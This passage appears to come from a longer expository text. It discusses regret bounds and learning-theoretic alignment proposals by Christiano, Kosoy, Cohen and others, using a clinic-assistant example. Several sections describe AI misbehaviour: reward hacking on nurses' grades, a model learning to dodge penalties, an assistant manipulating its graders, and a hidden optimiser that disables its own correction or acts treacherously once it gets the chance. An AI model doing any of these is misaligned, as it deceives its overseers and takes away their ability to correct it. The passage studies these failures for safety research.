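An online bound compares the agent with the best member of its class, which may itself perform poorly. A good total score can also hide serious errors. Christiano imagines a predictor that does at least as well as any human overall and is far better than people at predicting some trivial detail, such as the last digit of a laboratory reading. If it gets 1,000 more of these digits right than a person would, it can get 1,000 important questions wrong and still match the person's total, so if there are fewer than 1,000 important questions, it can get all of them wrong.

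Christiano's remedy is to add simple modifications of the predictor to the comparison class. One modification uses the predictor for the digits and human judgement for the important questions. It would score 1,000 points more than the predictor alone, so a predictor with small regret against the larger class could not behave this way for long. Christiano calls the approach unsatisfying. It works only if somebody includes the right modification, and the larger class changes whenever the predictor does.

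Nobody knows how large the relevant class is for neural networks. If every setting of a billion 16-bit weights counts as a separate candidate, the natural logarithm of the number of candidates, N, is about 11 billion. With regret of order √(T · ln N) over T decisions, the average loss falls below 0.1 only after about a trillion decisions, even if the system can check every candidate on every case. Networks learn many tasks from far less data, so this count is a poor measure of what they need, but theorists have no accepted replacement.

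Christiano replies that one can compare the system with the best model that training could find. He argues that if training fails to reach the optimum, the failure limits aligned and unaligned models alike. He concedes that this argument is heuristic, though he knows of no experiment that clearly contradicts it. The argument is a fair reason to expect a network to adapt after its inputs change. But the clinic can't use it to derive a number to put in a contract, or to predict how many patients the network will need to see before it adapts.

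### When the reward measures the wrong thing

Every bound on return or regret applies to the reward the system records. Suppose policy A is worth 4.0 per patient and gets an average grade of 4.0. Policy B is worth only 3.2, but the nurses give it an average of 4.1 because its notes sound confident. A learner with low regret on the grades will move to B. Its certificates will correctly show a graded return near 4.1 and a gap near zero. Meanwhile, the patients will lose 0.8 each, or 800,000 points over a million patients. By comparison, the regret rate for the ten-state clinic was only about 31,600.

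If the recorded return of every policy is within ζ of its true return, then

true gap ≤ recorded gap + 2ζ

because the error can flatter the agent's policy by ζ and count against the best policy by the same amount. Learning shrinks only the recorded gap. It can even do harm, since a worse learner that used A half the time would lose only half as much. Error budgets for released answers have the same limit: harmful advice that passes the hospital's dosage check uses up none of the 5%.

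Christiano acknowledges that nobody can compute the true value of every decision, since the right choice may depend on facts that emerge only years later. He also doubts that a system trained on questions people can answer can be relied on for questions they cannot. The system might learn to give the answer a person would give instead of the correct one. Both behaviours fit all the training data, and if no available data could distinguish them, no test could show which one the system had learned.

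The agent may also influence its own scores. Suppose the nurse scores all four possible actions after each patient, and the assistant can attach a note that makes her score its choice more generously. One kind of online guarantee treats her scores as a fixed sequence and compares the assistant with the best strategy for those scores. Another accounts for how each action changes the scores, so the assistant must compete with strategies that persuade her to give higher scores. Christiano expects the fixed-score guarantee to be easier to achieve and more useful for controlling AI.

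According to a later comment on *low stakes alignment*, existing techniques have essentially solved the low-stakes problem, though without anything close to a formal proof. Cursor's experience with Composer gives this view some support. When the model learned to avoid penalties instead of doing better work, Cursor noticed and changed the reward, which is how correction should work when stakes are low. But this depended on people recognising the behaviour as bad, which is harder when they do not understand what the system is doing.

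### Errors that stop the correction

*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists several reasons why a model that does well in training may act unsafely elsewhere. They include shifts in the inputs, hostile prompts, a misspecified reward, failures of human oversight and a hidden optimiser, which is a learned model that pursues its own aims. An online bound covers shifted inputs and, where a single failure does little harm, hostile prompts. It assumes that the reward is correctly specified and that human oversight works.

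A hidden optimiser could make its first serious error by disabling the training that would have corrected it. Step 1 of Christiano's argument would then no longer hold, so the argument would no longer limit later errors. Splitting a large task into small decisions and taking votes protects against scattered errors, but not against many small decisions that are wrong in the same way.

Christiano treats preventing catastrophes as a separate problem and says it is less clear how to formulate it. He hopes that a second AI system could search for inputs on which the first would fail catastrophically. This second system would only have to succeed on average, because it can search repeatedly. If it misses a dangerous flaw in 10% of searches, and its misses are independent, the chance that six searches all miss the flaw is one in a million. But repeated searches do not help if the system cannot recognise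 that kind of flaw.

### Why Kosoy wants regret bounds

Vanessa Kosoy, whose delegating agent avoids traps by asking an advisor, gives regret bounds a larger role. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes her programme to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Researchers could then use the theory to prove that a design is aligned under stated assumptions, and concentrate on whether those assumptions hold.

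By her definition, an agent has learned a fact when it behaves optimally given that fact. Learning which of several hypotheses is true therefore means approaching the best behaviour for the true one, and a regret bound limits how much the agent loses in the process. If an AI is supposed to learn human values, such a bound can show whether it has enough information to learn them in a practical amount of time.

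Kosoy does not think it is enough for an agent to be Bayes-optimal, which means having the best expected result under its initial beliefs. Such an agent may give up on an action that is a poor bet on average over the worlds it considers possible, even if that action is the best one in the world people actually live in. She also points out that humans can design rockets, although evolution shaped them for gathering berries and running from lions. She thinks this hints that intelligent agents have some guarantee that holds across environments.

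Kosoy's programme has to deal with several obstacles besides traps. For example, a terminal might give a reward only after the agent types a 20-bit password. This environment is easy to describe and the agent can always try again, but finding the password takes about half a million attempts on average. So a regret bound based only on the length of the environment's description and the time needed to move between states must grow steeply with at least one of them. Kosoy regards this as a flaw in how theorists usually state guarantees, not in the agent.

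A further problem is that people care about things they do not observe, such as how many people suffer from malaria. An agent could replace the unobserved value with the expected value given its observations. Suppose those observations fit two worlds equally well, and an action is worth 1 in one and 0 in the other. The expected value is 0.5 in both, so a guarantee about the expected value does not establish whether the action is worth 1 or 0 in the real world.

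### When the user is too complex to model

Realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, is especially doubtful when the environment contains people and other agents. If Alice and Bob each try to predict the other by simulation, the calculation never ends. Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism partly for such cases. It allows a hypothesis to be a set of probability distributions, so an agent can learn, for example, that every odd-numbered bit in a sequence is 0 without modeling the even-numbered bits.

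Kosoy has raised the same worry about her own proposals for alignment. A regret bound can formalise the idea that an AI acts on its user's preferences and beliefs, but it guarantees nothing if those beliefs are too complex for the AI to model. The AI might model the user well enough to exploit some of those beliefs, yet still be too weak to understand what it should not do. The danger may be greatest at intermediate capability, since a less capable AI could not do the damage and a more capable one might avoid the mistake.

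She therefore proposes a second requirement, a limit on what she calls dangerousness. It is defined relative to any event that the AI can observe, such as the arrival of a better assistant next year. The current assistant's dangerousness is the total value if the clinic keeps its usual protocol until the event, minus the total value if the assistant runs until then. In both cases, the best policy by the user's own values takes over afterwards. If the totals are 90 and 60, the assistant has a dangerousness of 30, even if its results were good before the event. Without the later event in the definition, the requirement would permit an AI that does no damage today but ruins its successors' chances.

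An AI could meet this requirement without fully understanding its user. It could test its predictions of the user's answers on a sample of questions, act only when the tested predictions show that the action is safe, and otherwise follow the protocol. Kosoy also sees a difficulty with this approach, because the AI may know what the user would answer today but can't prove that no future counterargument would change the user's mind.

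### Imitation that asks when models disagree

Imitation avoids the need to specify a reward. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies an agent that copies a human demonstrator in an environment that never resets. The agent starts with a list of models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities whenever the demonstrator acts. In each round it considers only the most probable models, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks the demonstrator to choose instead.

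Suppose two models of the nurse remain plausible:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Agent acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a further question | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Order a test | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Raise the priority | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Lower the priority | 0% | 5% | 0% |

The last column adds up to 75%, so the agent asks the nurse with 25% probability. If one of the two models is correct, the agent never chooses an action by itself more often than the nurse would. Including the rounds in which she chooses, each action is at most 1.25 times as likely as it would be if she made every decision, so an action she would never take remains impossible.

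Cohen and colleagues bound the probability of any event over a whole run in terms of its probability under the demonstrator alone. If a disaster is sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator, it therefore remains unlikely under the agent. The result requires that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose an action. For example, a nurse who pays less attention while the assistant is in charge would violate this condition.

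Let w be the initial probability of the true model and α the threshold below which the agent ignores a model. The true model stays in consideration throughout the run with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. If θ_t is the probability of asking in round t and A is the number of actions, the expected sum of all the θ_t³ is at most

A · (24/w + 12) / α³

so the agent asks ever more rarely, though it may never stop. As α has to be well below w, the limit grows like 1/w⁴. If the demonstrator takes one more bit to describe, and w halves as a result, the limit rises by a factor of 16.

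In a simulation, the agent used about half a million models of the demonstrator to recommend restaurants to three demanding clients of a travel agency. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 rounds, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. The theorem does not explain this success, because with equal initial probabilities its limit on the sum is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, and the sum cannot exceed 32,768 anyway. Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a period in which the demonstrator makes every decision, which would usually raise the true model's probability. They also acknowledge that a real person will never match a computer model exactly.

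### Does this deal with hidden aims?

A hidden optimiser might imitate the nurse perfectly until it gets a chance to do harm. A learner that trains once and then stops has no protection against this, because such a model fits all the training data. In Cohen and colleagues' algorithm, the model is one entry on the list. When it predicts the harmful action, the true model gives that action a probability of zero, so the agent asks the nurse. Her answer then counts against the treacherous model. In this sense, the algorithm addresses learned models with their own aims without having to recognise them.

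There may be a great many such models, however, each going wrong at a different moment. Cohen and colleagues describe a similar worst case, in which one model disagrees with the truth in round 1, another in round 2, and so on. Each question then rules out only one model. The agent may have to keep asking for a very long time, and the nurse has to be available each time.

A more basic objection is that no current method of training large networks performs this calculation. Gradient descent produces a single network, not a list of models guaranteed to include the true one. A developer could train several networks and have the agent ask for help when they disagree, an approach that made an imitator more robust in one of the experiments Cohen and colleagues review. But networks trained on the same data may share a flaw and so agree on a harmful action. If a powerful search process selected the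 models, that process might also have aims of its own. The theorem therefore solves the problem for an idealised learner whose list already includes the true model, but does not show how to build such a learner.

### Learning a goal that only the human knows

In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant share a goal that only the human knows. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves regret bounds for a repeated version of this game. In each round, the human sees the current preference and takes an action. The assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the same reward.

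The human's action completes part of the task and also helps the assistant infer what the human wants. Suppose a nurse has two buttons and sometimes wants a referral, sometimes a test. Either button can stand for either request, as long as the nurse and the assistant agree on what each button means. If both keep changing their interpretation, they may never agree. In the proposed solution, the human rarely changes strategy and the assistant adapts quickly.

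Assistance regret compares the pair's total reward with 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of strategies would have earned in hindsight. If the best pair would earn 0.9 per round, the guarantee approaches only 0.57 per round. Over a million rounds, the pair could earn about 330,000 less than the best pair, plus any regret, and still meet the guarantee. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction with regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds and only polynomially with the size of the game.

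Regret against this reduced standard is of order T^(3/4) over T rounds, or √T if the two sides share a codebook from the start. With four actions each and a million rounds, the full expressions come to about 7.7 million and 3.4 million, ignoring constants. Both exceed the maximum possible total reward, which is 1 million.

The human also has to follow a prescribed algorithm, which few nurses would do. The preferences may change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed in advance, so the theorem doesn't cover an assistant that influences what people want. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that there are fundamental limits to what the pair can learn if preferences can respond to earlier rounds. The assistant also sees the true reward after every round, though never the preference itself, whereas in the clinic it would see only the nurse's grade.
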